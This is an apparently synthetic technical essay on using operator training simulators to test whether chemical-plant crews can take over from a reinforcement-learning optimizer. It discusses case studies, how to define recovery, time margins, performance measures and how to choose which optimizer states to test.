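# Testing on training simulators whether operators can take over a plant from a learned optimizer

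## Learned optimizers, operator takeover and training simulators

A learned optimizer is software that adjusts an industrial plant's valves or setpoints to meet an objective, such as lower energy use. It learns its control strategy through training instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The training is often reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, usually on a simulated plant, and receives a higher numerical score for those that serve the objective. Operators stay on duty while the software runs and must take control if it fails or has to be switched off. One way to test whether they still can is to have them try it on an operator training simulator, a working model of a plant that chemical companies already use to teach their staff.

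ENEOS Materials, a Japanese producer of synthetic rubber, runs a learned optimizer on a distillation tower at its Yokkaichi plant. The tower purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, because neither ordinary feedback controllers nor the model-based layer above them (advanced process control) could do this. ENEOS and Yokogawa, which supplies the control system, trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the tower. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller set the valves itself. Operators never took over manually, and the tower produced nothing off-spec. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning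 in control of a chemical plant* reports more than four years of routine use. Rule-based limits confine the controller's actions, the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control.

That article is trade coverage sponsored by Yokogawa of a talk that an ENEOS manager gave at Yokogawa's own user conference. Yokogawa's press releases and customer story supply most of the remaining detail, so none of this is independent evidence. Even if every figure were exact, we couldn't tell from 35 days without a manual takeover how a takeover would have gone. The same question will come up at other sites. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes several coordinated agents of the same type controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant.

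### Why taking over may be hard

The tower's operators may not recognize the condition in which the controller leaves it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that during the 35 days several operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it did things with the valves that they had not thought of. They also say that a person cannot operate the two valves at the same time, as the controller does. The liquid level stays within about 5 per cent of its target, so the most obvious number on the screen may look normal. But Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, and a column that holds its level on so much less steam probably has a different heat balance from the one its operators knew. Such a condition is an optimizer-chosen state, meaning a combination of levels, temperatures, flows,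 valve positions and trends that the plant reached because the optimizer steered it there. A familiar state is one that the crew regularly runs by hand.

Operators also no longer get regular practice. The shifts used to make a round of adjustments every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year between them. Yokogawa (2022) described the operators' role in the 35-day run as monitoring, and the company later listed the end of manual inputs among the benefits. After four years of this, an experienced operator is out of practice, and a recent recruit may never have balanced the two valves. The Yokkaichi staff do see a benefit, since people can learn new techniques by watching the controller. But watching has limits as a way to learn, and because the crew did not make the adjustments that brought the tower to its present state, they may not know why the valves are set as they are.

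The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants long before reinforcement learning reached them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automation leaves operators the tasks that designers could not automate, including takeover in abnormal conditions, while removing the daily practice that would keep them able to do those tasks. Skill in the size and timing of control moves fades without use, and someone who only watches does not know the current state of the process as well as a person at the controls. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

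Her paper is a short argument from earlier studies, and she had conventional automation in mind. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident that shows the same difficulty in a working plant, an air separation unit that supplies oxygen to a Chinese steelmaker. The unit was run by a model-predictive controller, which computes its moves from a mathematical model of the plant and involves no reinforcement learning. While the controller was changing the unit's load, an engineer's recalibration left a key measurement about 2.6 per cent below its true value, and the controller acted on the false reading. The operators did not understand its behaviour and left it running until an alarm sounded, with an indicator of nitrogen blockage at 97 per cent. They then controlled the unit by hand so sluggishly that the indicator fell past 92 per cent, the point at which production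 must stop, and the accident lasted six hours. A faulty measurement created that state, whereas an optimizer may reach an unfamiliar one while working as intended. Nobody can tell from a single accident whether a better crew would have saved the situation or whether it was already beyond saving when the operators took over, but a simulator can replay the same moment.

### The training simulator

Cuypers, Boelen and Logist (2025), in *Exploiting Operator Training Systems in chemical plants*, describe the simulators that the chemical company BASF uses at Antwerp. Their core is a dynamic process model, which uses mass and energy balances, reaction kinetics and equipment data to calculate how the plant changes from moment to moment. An emulation of the control system runs the same loops and sequences as the plant's own computers, and another emulation reproduces the separate safety system that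 trips equipment. Trainees monitor and control the simulated plant through screens that copy or imitate those in the control room. A trainer starts scenarios and disturbances from a separate console, the instructor station.

A simulator also needs saved starting conditions, each a set of values for the model and its controllers, so that successive crews can start with an identical plant. Yang and colleagues' simulator uses this function when a trainee asks for help. The software saves the state of the process, runs ahead to work out its advice and then restores that state. A takeover test depends on saved conditions more than on any other part of the simulator, because the tester has to load a state that came from the optimizer's operation rather than one an instructor prepared for a lesson.

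Simulators differ in how closely they match the plant. BASF's high-fidelity systems, typically used for plants with more than 5,000 input and output signals, have the same screens as the plant and virtually identical control components. Its mid-fidelity systems serve plants with 1,000 to 2,000 signals and cost much less. Their models are simpler, valve behaviour may be linear, and they typically cannot simulate a start-up. Engineers validate a simulator's model section by section against plant data, but good agreement in normal operation does not show how accurate the model is far from those conditions. Simulators also need updating as the plant changes, typically once or twice a year according to Cuypers and colleagues.

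The simulators are used mostly for training. Beginners learn to read the process, more advanced trainees practise load changes and small disturbances, and experienced operators use the high-fidelity systems to rehearse full start-ups, shutdowns and major equipment failures. For sessions without an instructor, BASF sometimes sets performance measures, such as reaching a goal within a time limit without exceeding certain process values. These are close to what a takeover test would record. Engineers also use the simulators to try out control changes and to support safety studies. For its steam cracker, the largest plant on the Antwerp site, BASF developed an automatic sequence that moves around 150 setpoints, valves and other variables to bring the plant to a safe, stable condition after a serious disturbance. Before the sequence went into the real plant, engineers verified it on the simulator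 and operators learned there what to expect from it.

### The test and the meaning of a failure

An engineer selects states to which the optimizer has steered the plant and loads them, one at a time, into the training simulator, where a crew sits at the screens. At the moment of takeover, the optimizer stops acting, and the crew tries to bring the plant to an end state that the testers named beforehand, within stated limits and time. Each such run is called a drill, and a successful one is called a recovery. The same crew also does drills from familiar states, because testers learn little about the optimizer from a crew that struggles everywhere.

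Bainbridge was cautious about using simulators to prepare operators for extreme situations, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. This objection applies only partly to states chosen by an optimizer. If the plant has already been in such a state, its instruments have recorded it, so the starting point is known at least as well as the instruments can measure it. It is still uncertain how the plant would respond once a crew began to move it to another state.

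A failed drill can have four explanations, each with a different remedy. One is that the state may be physically hard. If the optimizer has run a liquid inventory or cooling reserve so low that no crew could act in time, training won't help, and the plant should keep the optimizer out of that region. Further runs from the same state, one with nobody acting and others with the best operator available, help to establish this. *OperAItor* (2026), a simulator study of software agents that respond to faults in a chemical process, compares the number of plant stops with each agent and with none. In one slowly developing reactor fault, some agents repeatedly cut throughput and changed the pressure setpoint, which destabilized the balance between the reactor and the column. So a state can be hard even when there is plenty of time, because the obvious remedy for one symptom causes trouble elsewhere.

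A crew may also fail to recover from a recoverable state because it was unprepared. The operators may have lacked manual skill, an applicable procedure, or an understanding of what the optimizer had been doing. If other crews succeed from the same state, or this crew does after instruction, the remedy is training. A skilled crew can also fail because the takeover surprised it while it was busy with something else, even if it might have recovered with advance notice. In that case the plant would try earlier warnings and a better handover. An announced drill would not have exposed this weakness.

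The last possibility is that the simulator didn't match the real plant. A crew could pass on a lenient simulator and fail in the control room, or the reverse. Learned optimizers usually train on a simulator too. The Yokkaichi controller trained on a model built in OmegaLand, a commercial simulation package, and *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes an operator training simulator at Mitsui Chemicals built in the same package. Sharing a package is harmless in itself. But if a plant used the same process model for both jobs, an error that made a state seem safe during the optimizer's training could also make it seem easy to recover from in the drill, so the drill would appear to confirm that the state was safe.

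More than one of these explanations can also apply to the same result. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, one trainee took over later than the other, so started from a worse plant condition, and scored lower. Both the trainee and the plant's condition contributed to the low score, and the score alone does not separate their effects.

### The evidence so far

Very little published work addresses this question directly. Searches of preprints found no drill in which operators took over a plant in a state that a learned optimizer had chosen, though a company could well have run one without publishing it. Much of the useful experimental work on takeover comes from nuclear control rooms and flight simulators, where crews, procedures and time scales differ from those of a chemical plant.

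The experiment by Yang and colleagues is the nearest thing to such a drill. They took two novice operators of similar initial skill and trained one with a software instructor and the other with the plant's chief operator. Both then supervised a model-predictive controller through three load changes on the simulator. The controller was set to make wrong decisions at certain times, and the trainee had to notice, take control and bring the process to its target. The shortest delay between a wrong decision and a takeover was 114 seconds, which the researchers attribute to how slowly the process responds to a bad move. The novice with the software instructor took over sooner and scored higher, but with one person in each group, the difference could come from the individuals rather than their training. The experiment shows that a training simulator can host a controller and let an operator take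 over from it in the middle of a task. It doesn't show how well operators take over when the controller has made no error but has moved the plant to operating conditions they have never run it in.

In other, larger experiments, people run the plant with advice from software. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, put 47 participants in a simulated control room for formaldehyde production, some with advice from a system that included reinforcement learning and some without. The advice reduced perceived workload and improved situational awareness in the scenarios tested. Because the participants controlled the plant throughout, none of them had to take over from the software.

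At its Scotford site in Alberta, Shell tested a learned agent on a training simulator and judged it against operators, rather than testing whether operators could take over from it. *AI Driven Autonomous Plant Operation for Shell Scotford* (Dalawampu, Thomerson and Smith, 2023) describes the project, a proof of concept on a column that purifies ethylene glycol. When an upset upstream cuts off the feed, operators must manually put the column into total reflux, where the condensed vapour returns to the column and no product leaves, and keep it warm until the feed comes back. The team trained a reinforcement-learning agent to do this on a cut-down simulation, then tested it on a version of the training simulator called "OTS Lite" in 27 cases, 18 of them upsets such as a dip in steam supply or an air leak into the vacuum system. They compared the results with benchmark runs by operators, plant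 records and operators' own judgement.

AVEVA's *AI-driven autonomous plant operation for Shell Scotford* (2023), an abstract from the simulation company that took part, describes the agent's performance as highly satisfactory in most cases and sometimes tighter than the operator benchmark. The comparison is a little uneven because the operators made their benchmark runs on the full site simulator, while the agent ran on the lighter version. Dalawampu and colleagues also report that steam use was about 59 per cent lower than in the baseline data. An operator who took over from the agent might therefore have found the column in a condition that never arose in the operators' own runs. The published results include no such handover, although the team had already connected the agent to a training simulator and collected reference runs from operators, which is much of what a takeover drill would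 need.

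## Defining recovery and choosing what to measure

An operator who took over Shell's glycol column and held it in total reflux, as the learned agent did, would keep it safe and ready to restart but would produce no glycol. Whether that counts as recovery depends on the end state the testers have specified. Most of their other measurements also depend on that choice.

### The end state that counts as recovery

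A process plant has three realistic end states. The most demanding is stable manual production, in which the crew runs the plant by hand and keeps its product within specification. Next is a controlled shutdown, in which the crew stops the plant in an orderly way or puts it in a holding condition such as total reflux. The least demanding is an automatic trip that leaves the plant safe. The safety system stops equipment when a variable reaches a preset limit, and the crew only has to let it work and check the result.

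Suppose a crew takes over a distillation column that the optimizer has been running on unusually little steam. The liquid level at the bottom climbs, the crew adds steam too late, and after some argument they cut the feed and put the column into total reflux, where it settles without a trip. The crew passes if the testers defined recovery as a controlled shutdown, but fails if they required stable production. If the crew had argued for longer, the high level would have tripped the column, and only testers who accept a safe trip would have passed them. But those testers would also have to pass a crew that did nothing, so their drill would mostly test the safety system.

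The definition of recovery should follow from what the plant expects of its operators. A company that must not interrupt supply needs evidence that operators can keep producing manually. One that mainly wants to know whether it can switch the optimizer off safely may settle for a controlled shutdown. A trip is harder to accept as a routine outcome, because the safety system is a last resort and a trip can stress equipment and make restarting difficult. Testers can record how far each run got, but they need to set the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, when a crew loses production, testers will be tempted to decide that the crew had meant to shut the plant down.

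The definition should also state how long the important variables must stay within their limits before a run counts as a recovery, because a column can look steady for ten minutes while its composition drifts.

### Time available, time required and time margin

Time available is the time from takeover until the plant crosses a limit if nobody acts effectively. Time required is the time a crew needs, again from takeover, to complete the actions that secure recovery. The time margin is the difference:

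time margin = time available − time required

If a column would reach its trip limit after 20 minutes without intervention and the crew finishes its corrections after 14 minutes, the margin is 6 minutes.

To measure the time available, testers load the state, stop the optimizer and let the simulator run, with nobody touching the controls, until a variable crosses a limit. They have to stop the optimizer exactly as it would stop in the plant, because the time differs depending on whether its last valve positions stay frozen or the ordinary controllers underneath hold its last setpoints or return to older ones. The relevant limit also depends on the end state. It is the trip point if the crew must keep the plant in production, or the point where equipment would suffer damage if a safe trip is acceptable. In the second case, testers may have to disable the simulated trip to find out when damage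 would occur.

The plant can cross a limit sooner with a crew acting than it did in this run, because poor actions can make matters worse, as they did for some of the software agents in *OperAItor*. Testers should therefore also record when the plant crosses a limit in the crewed runs. From some states, an untouched plant never reaches a limit. The crew is then under no time pressure, and the drill can only show whether the crew reaches the end state.

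The time required comes from timed runs with real crews. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on fires at nuclear plants, splits this time into diagnosis and implementation. Diagnosis time is spent working out what the data mean and deciding to act. Implementation time is spent on the action itself, including fetching tools, walking to the equipment and checking that the action worked. The split is useful in a takeover drill because a crew that diagnoses slowly may need a display of what the optimizer was doing, while one that acts slowly may need fewer manual steps.

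The NRC starts timing at the cue for an action, such as an alarm. In a takeover drill, timing starts at takeover, so if the first alarm sounds five minutes later, those five minutes count. This is stricter but fair, because noticing that the plant is drifting is part of the crew's job. However, timing from takeover leaves out any time when a faulty controller was still in charge, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

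Testers can only tell in hindsight which action secured the recovery, so they need to keep the simulator running until the end state has held for the agreed time. A crew that never reaches that point has no value for time required and should be recorded as a failure, because averaging only the successful crews would make the takeover look easier than it was.

### Why a demonstrated time needs an allowance

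The NRC wrote its guidance for operators who leave the control room during a fire to work valves and switches by hand, so that the reactor can reach a safe hot shutdown. Plant owners had asked to rely on such actions where they could not meet the rules on fire barriers, and NRC staff needed a way to judge the requests. The NRC did not consider it enough for owners to show that an operator had done the job in time during a walk-through.

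NRC distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. An action is feasible if someone can complete it within the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. In NRC's example, an operator succeeds once in three attempts, which shows that the action is feasible but does not establish that it is reliable. Likewise, a single successful takeover drill shows only that the takeover is feasible.

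For an action to count as reliable and not just feasible, the NRC asks for extra time on top of the demonstrated time, for three reasons. First, fires and plant conditions vary, so the time available may be shorter than calculated. Second, a demonstration omits some of the difficulties of a real fire. The corridor has no smoke in it, and an operator at a running reactor may only be able to mime turning a valve. In a real fire, a door may be locked, a handwheel stiff or the right person on the far side of the site. Third, people and crews differ in strength, memory, teamwork and response to pressure. The extra time should also let operators recover from an initial error.

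The amount of extra time is partly a matter of judgement, and the NRC convened a panel of experts twice in 2004 to estimate it. The NRC expects a simple justification to be enough when operators have several hours for a straightforward task. When the task is complex and they have tens of minutes at most, it asks for much more rigorous analysis and concedes that a plain pass-or-fail evaluation may not be possible. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, an evaluation for one nuclear plant, applies this guidance to the actions operators might need to take after a single fire outside the control room.

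Smoke and locked doors matter less to a crew working at screens, and a time margin that suited a nuclear plant would need fresh justification elsewhere. The reasoning behind the margin carries over better. A drill may leave out the field operator who takes ten minutes to reach a sticking valve, a level transmitter that reads wrong, or trouble in a neighbouring unit that occupies half the crew. Testers should list such omissions, estimate the delay each could cause and require the time margin to exceed the total. They should also avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. If they have tested several crews and already use a slow crew's time, the margin needs to cover less of the variation between crews.

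### The formaldehyde-plant experiments

The fullest published example of such measurements in a process control room comes from Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and their partners. They simulated a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, with about 80 alarms, and asked people to deal with faults in it. The experiments tested decision support, not takeover from an optimizer.

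*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25. They formed four groups of 23, and the analysis covers 87 participants. Group 1 had unprioritized alarms and paper procedures. Group 2 had prioritized alarms, and Group 3 had prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures. Group 4 had the same setup as Group 3, plus an AI system that detected faults early, explained their consequences and suggested steps. Participants trained for an hour and then spent about an hour on three scenarios.

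In the easiest scenario, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly while turning down a pump to keep the tank pressure up. In the hardest, a temperature controller in the heat recovery section failed, the reactor began to overheat, and many alarms appeared on the screen. The participant could not repair this fault from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down until the 18th minute, by which time a field operator would supposedly have fixed the cooling system.

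So in the hardest scenario "recovery" meant holding out, and the scoring rules show how much depends on such a choice. The researchers recorded an error if the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm, and they rated overall performance "good" for a time of 850 to 900 seconds. That time seems to mean how long the participant held out. If so, someone who lasted 870 seconds and then let the reactor overheat would have earned both a "good" and an error. For the tank scenarios, they ranked outcomes from safe to implosion and treated a shutdown as worse than air getting into the tank. A tester concerned mainly with safety might well reverse that order, because air above methanol can form a flammable mixture.

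The AI advice helped most in the easier scenarios. Compared with Group 3, Group 4 reacted and recovered faster in both tank scenarios and had better outcomes when the nitrogen supply failed. Some of the speed probably came from earlier notice, since reaction and recovery were timed from the fault and the system could alert participants before the first alarm. In the hardest scenario, the only significant difference was that Group 4 acknowledged more alarms. Prioritized alarms seemed to help in that scenario, where Group 2 made fewer errors than Group 1 (p = 0.034), but this was one of 31 statistical tests between the two groups, and one or two results at that level would be likely by chance.

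The researchers also fitted two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression, to predict success from behaviour in the logs. The table gives the models' average estimated probabilities of success, not counts of successful runs.

| Group | Nitrogen supply failure: Bayesian network | Nitrogen supply failure: logistic regression | Reactor overheating: Bayesian network | Reactor overheating: logistic regression |
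|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unprioritized alarms, paper procedures | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 2: prioritized alarms, paper procedures | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 3: prioritized alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 4: as Group 3, plus AI advice | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The reactor scenario is by far the hardest in both models, but the group that handled it best is Group 2 in the Bayesian network and Group 4 in the logistic regression. Because the participants were students and the probabilities depend so much on the model, a plant can learn little from them about its own operators. The experiments are more useful as evidence about the measures.

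### What to record in a drill

A takeover drill can use most of the measures already listed for validating nuclear control rooms. *Integrated System Validation* (NUREG/CR-6393, 1997), a method that O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues wrote for the NRC, covers plant performance, the operators' tasks, situation awareness, mental workload, and physical factors such as body size and physiological response. They wanted to validate whole control rooms for new reactors. They argued that showing each component was reliable was not enough, because the performance of a complex system emerges from how people and equipment work together.

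Plant performance is the first thing to measure because it determines whether the crew met the definition of recovery. The simulator logs every variable, so testers can see which limits the plant crossed, for how long and by how much. These data cannot show why the plant ended up in its final state. A crew may do nothing useful while the plant settles by itself, or do everything right when the plant is already beyond recovery. Crews that perform differently can also get similar outcomes. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, which used the same simulator, people with AI advice were faster and more accurate than people without it, yet the consequences for the plant were nearly the same.

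A log of operator actions fills part of this gap. It records the time of each input, and testers can find omissions by comparing it with the steps the situation required. But it doesn't record what operators intended. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a participant who pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a display, because both buttons were blue. In the log, this would look like a decision to stop the plant. Testers can catch such cases by having an observer in the room or talking to the operator afterwards.

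Testers should record the first action without rewarding speed for its own sake, because a crew that has just taken over an unfamiliar plant might sensibly spend a few minutes reading the trends. Amazu and colleagues (2025) measured reaction time up to the moment a participant switched the relevant control to manual, and it did not help either of their final models predict error. The number of alarms and the choice of scenario were much better predictors.

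Accuracy is harder to score when the operator takes over from a state the optimizer chose. The formaldehyde researchers measured how far a participant's setting was from the middle of the range in the written procedure. Abbas and colleagues point out that this reference does not adapt to the current state of the plant. If the optimizer has left a column with half its usual steam flow, the setting in the procedure may be wrong for the first ten minutes, and a skilled operator who departs from it would score badly. Missing accuracy scores also need care. Amazu and colleagues replaced six of them with zero, which means a perfect result on a squared-error scale.

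Situation awareness means knowing the plant's present condition and where it is heading. The formaldehyde researchers measured it in two ways. After each scenario, participants rated their own understanding on a questionnaire. During the scenario, an observer asked which alarm needed checking first, why it had gone off and what the participant expected to change after acting. The observer asked most participants these questions around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes.

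Self-ratings measure how well people think they understand, so a crew with a confident but wrong picture of the plant will rate itself highly. Questions during the run test understanding more directly, and Amazu and colleagues (2024) found them more informative. However, the simulator kept running while participants answered, and some found the interruption intrusive when they were short of time. A question about which alarm matters most may also prompt a crew to look for it. In a takeover drill, it would be safer to ask such questions in separate runs from those used to measure the time required.

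The experiments also show why awareness needs its own measure. Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract and conclusion that the AI advice raised situation awareness. But in their detailed results they report lower awareness scores for the group with the advice, and they accept this in their discussion. So people can perform better while understanding less, at least when software tells them what to do. After a takeover that software is gone, and a crew used to following it might never have built up its own understanding.

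For workload, the researchers used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and one's own performance. A high score can reveal that a crew recovered the plant but had no spare capacity, which neither the plant data nor the action log would show. A low score may mean that the task was easy or that the crew missed the problem. People fill in the questionnaire after the run, so knowing how it ended may affect their answers. Wristbands and eye trackers take measurements during the run, but their readings can be hard to interpret. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the group with AI advice had higher skin conductance, often a sign of stress, and a lower pulse rate, which usually suggests the opposite.

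### Setting the pass marks

After choosing a measure, evaluators still have to decide what score is good enough. They can base the pass mark on a requirement, a benchmark, a norm or expert judgement. O'Hara and colleagues count poorly specified criteria among the weaknesses that undermine a validation.

A requirement, such as the level below which a pump runs dry, comes from the plant's design or safety analysis. Requirements are the firmest basis for limits on plant variables and for the time margin. Where the plant has no such figure, testers can compare performance with a benchmark, which is a reference people already accept. Shell, for example, compared its agent with operators' own runs. For a takeover drill, the natural benchmark is the same crew's performance from a familiar state. This comparison shows whether optimizer-chosen states are harder, but a crew can match its usual performance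 and still be too slow.

A norm compares a crew with other crews, which can mislead. In the tank scenarios of the formaldehyde experiments, Amazu and colleagues (2025) called a recovery "optimal" if it was in the fastest quarter, "good" if it was in the next quarter and "poor" otherwise. By that rule about half of the recoveries must be poor, even in the easiest scenario, where the probability of success was above 0.9 in both models. Also, nobody has published results from takeover drills that could supply a norm. Expert judgement can be used for qualities that have no natural numerical measure, such as whether the crew communicated well or understood the optimizer's last moves. The experts should write down what they expect before they see the runs, and preferably should not have trained the crew.

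### Three comparison runs

The measurements show how a crew failed, but they may not show whether the cause was a difficult plant state or an unprepared or surprised crew. Three further runs, each changing one thing, help distinguish these causes.

In one comparison run, the same crew takes over from a familiar state and aims for the same end state. If the crew fails there too, the problem lies in its general manual skill, and the optimizer only exposed it. If the crew succeeds, the unfamiliar state is the more likely cause of the original failure, provided that the two runs were otherwise similar. For example, a run with an hour available in the familiar state is a poor comparison for one with ten minutes in the state the optimizer chose. Practice can also distort the result, because a crew usually does better on its second run of the day. Testers can vary the order from crew to crew to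 account for this. O'Hara and colleagues illustrate one way to do so, a Latin square in which three crews each meet three scenarios in a different order.

Another run starts from the original state but gives control to an automatic fallback, such as conventional feedback loops or a fixed sequence like the one BASF built for its steam cracker. If the fallback reaches the end state, the original state is recoverable, at least by a machine, and it might be better to let the fallback run the plant for the first minutes after the optimizer stops. Conventional controllers could not match the optimizer's work at Yokkaichi, but a fallback only has to bring the column to a safe condition. If the fallback fails, the original state may still be recoverable, because engineers probably tuned the fallback for familiar conditions.

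Abbas and colleagues come close to this comparison. They let learned agents handle the tank and reactor faults alone, and report that the agents steered the simulated plant back towards normal. The agent controlled the reactor temperature through repeated abrupt changes that rose and fell in a wave. An operator facing many alarms could hardly copy that by hand, so software may be able to recover the plant from a state that a person could not. The agents had also trained for those particular faults, unlike a general-purpose fallback.

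In the remaining comparison, a crew takes over from the same state after a warning. The testers tell it when the optimizer will stop and let it study the screens first. If warned crews succeed where unwarned ones failed, surprise probably caused the failures. Testers need different crews for the two conditions, or different states of similar difficulty, because a crew that has done the unannounced run already knows the state and expects a takeover. The warning should cover only the timing. If testers also explain what the optimizer has been doing, a crew could succeed because of the explanation, which would suggest a need for training instead.

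None of these comparisons can expose an error in the simulator, because all of them run on it.

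## Choosing which of the optimizer's states to test

An optimizer that acts every five minutes produces about 105,000 recorded states a year, but a crew can practice taking over from perhaps a few dozen of them. How to interpret the results depends on which states the testers pick, because almost any crew will pass from calm states, while even a good crew may fail most of the time from the worst states a computer can find. To choose sensibly, testers first need to know how an optimizer comes to run a plant differently from its operators.

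### How an optimizer reaches unfamiliar states

Many objectives keep improving until the plant meets a limit, so an optimizer tends to run close to limits. In *Control of A Polyol Process Using Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Rendall and colleagues trained a controller on a detailed simulation of an industrial batch process for polyols, which are ingredients of polyurethane. The controller set the temperature and the feed rates of two reactants, ethylene oxide and propylene oxide, and its reward was higher the sooner a batch met its four end conditions. Within the existing bounds, its feeds were almost the same as those in the recipe that engineers had optimized. The researchers then raised the upper bounds on all three variables, and the batch time fell by 18 per cent because the controller fed the reactants faster, with pauses for them to react.

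The unfamiliar operation here came from the wider bounds, not the learning method. An operator who took over during a fast feed might find more unreacted oxide in the reactor than in any manual batch, although the study did not examine takeovers.

An optimizer may also stop short of a limit. Singh, Stolte and colleagues, in *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a steady-state model of a Shell reactor system with 52 adjustable variables and 228 outputs to keep within bounds. When tested on catalyst conditions that were not in its training, one agent left some of the permitted feed unused. When the researchers shared the leftover feed equally among the reactors, median production rose from 9.04 to 9.18 tonnes a day, still below the 9.33 that a conventional optimizer achieved. Another agent produced some solutions that broke constraints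 but still scored highly despite the penalty, so the researchers had to filter them out. Testers therefore need to see where an optimizer takes the plant, because they can't work it out from the objective alone.

The 52 variables also allow many combinations that nobody has tried. Even if each variable could only be high or low, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion combinations. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that ran the chillers of two real building complexes and used 9 and 13 per cent less energy than the rule-based controllers. The rule-based controllers kept a fixed temperature setpoint for the water that carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. The learned controller often set it lower, so that the towers worked harder, the chillers worked less and the whole plant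 used less power.

The controller also learned to compensate for a bad sensor. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, but the chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one used to check that limit, so the controller gave the chiller a setpoint of 47°F. An operator who took over might well think this was an error and lower the setpoint to 45°F. In a cooling plant that mistake only wastes energy, but a similar one in a reactor could be more serious.

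Optimizers can also reduce a plant's buffers, because spare capacity usually costs money. In the simpler simulated tasks of *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the best policy is to run the fewest chillers allowed, or to make the chilled water as warm as allowed. If the only running chiller trips, no other is already working, and warmer water can absorb less heat before it exceeds its limit. But an optimizer can also increase the buffers. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned from Google's system to spread the cooling load over more equipment, and were surprised when it made colder water than normal in winter. Both habits were new to the staff, yet they might give a crew more time after a takeover. Testers should therefore measure how unfamiliar a state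 is separately from how difficult it is to take over in.

### Sampling the log at random

The simplest way to choose states is at random. Testers take a period in which one version of the optimizer ran the plant, list every time step at which it was in control, and use a random number generator to pick, say, 30 of them. They use a chosen state even if it looks dull and report it as missing if it will not load, because the sample would no longer be random if they swapped it for a more interesting one.

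Since every time step had the same chance of selection, the share of failed drills estimates how often a takeover at a random moment would fail, but only under conditions like those in the log. Luo and colleagues ran each of their tests for three months, between the cooler and warmer seasons, and the controller's advantage varied with the outdoor temperature and the building's load. A sample from such a log would be poor evidence about takeovers in midwinter. The buildings produced about 300 records a day, but neighbouring records are so similar that ten from one quiet afternoon provide little more information than one, so testers should spread their draws over many days.

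Random sampling is a poor way to find rare problems. If one state in 200 is beyond recovery, 30 independent draws will include no such state about 86 per cent of the time.

### Selecting by distance from manual operation

Testers who want to know whether unfamiliarity itself makes crews fail need states that are unfamiliar to different degrees. They can start from records of manual operation, choose the variables that matter to a crew and divide each one by its usual spread, so that a pressure in pascals doesn't swamp a temperature in degrees. For each state *x* in the optimizer's log, they then find the closest manual record *h*:

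distance(*x*) = minimum over all *h* of √ Σᵢ ((*x*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ)²

Here *s*ᵢ is the usual spread of variable *i* under manual control. Testers rank the states by distance and run drills starting from some near, some middling and some far ones. If failures become more common with distance while the time available stays about the same, unfamiliarity is the likely cause.

Comparing a state with whole records catches unusual combinations that checking each variable separately would miss. For example, operators may often have run a column with a high feed on some days and with little steam on others. A state that combines the two is within the normal range of each variable but far from anything they have done.

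Choosing the variables is difficult. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that a distillation column alone may have hundreds of state variables. If most of them are irrelevant to the crew, they will outweigh the few that matter. Luo and colleagues cut 176 available measurements to 50 for their controller, partly on the advice of cooling experts, and a tester could ask operators to make a similar cut. Even then, nobody can say exactly how many degrees should count as much as a stopped pump, so it is worth checking whether the ranking holds under a different scaling. The manual records must also be recent enough to reflect the present crew's experience. At a plant such as Yokkaichi, where manual adjustment ended years ago, a state may be close to the old records and still be new to half the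 shift.

### Searching for the worst case

A nearby state may be more dangerous than a distant one, so testers who mainly want to find dangerous states should search for them directly. In a takeover test, they would look for states that the optimizer could reach and that leave the crew the least time available. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a suitable method from aviation, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail in simulation.

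Their simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. A separate learning program chooses a disturbance at each step and receives a reward designed to lead it to failures:

- If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a fixed reward, usually written *R*ᴇ, of zero or more.
- If the run ends without one, it loses *d*, the "miss distance", which measures how close the run came to a failure.
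- At every earlier step it receives log *p*(*x* | *s*), where *p* is the probability density of disturbance *x* in state *s*.

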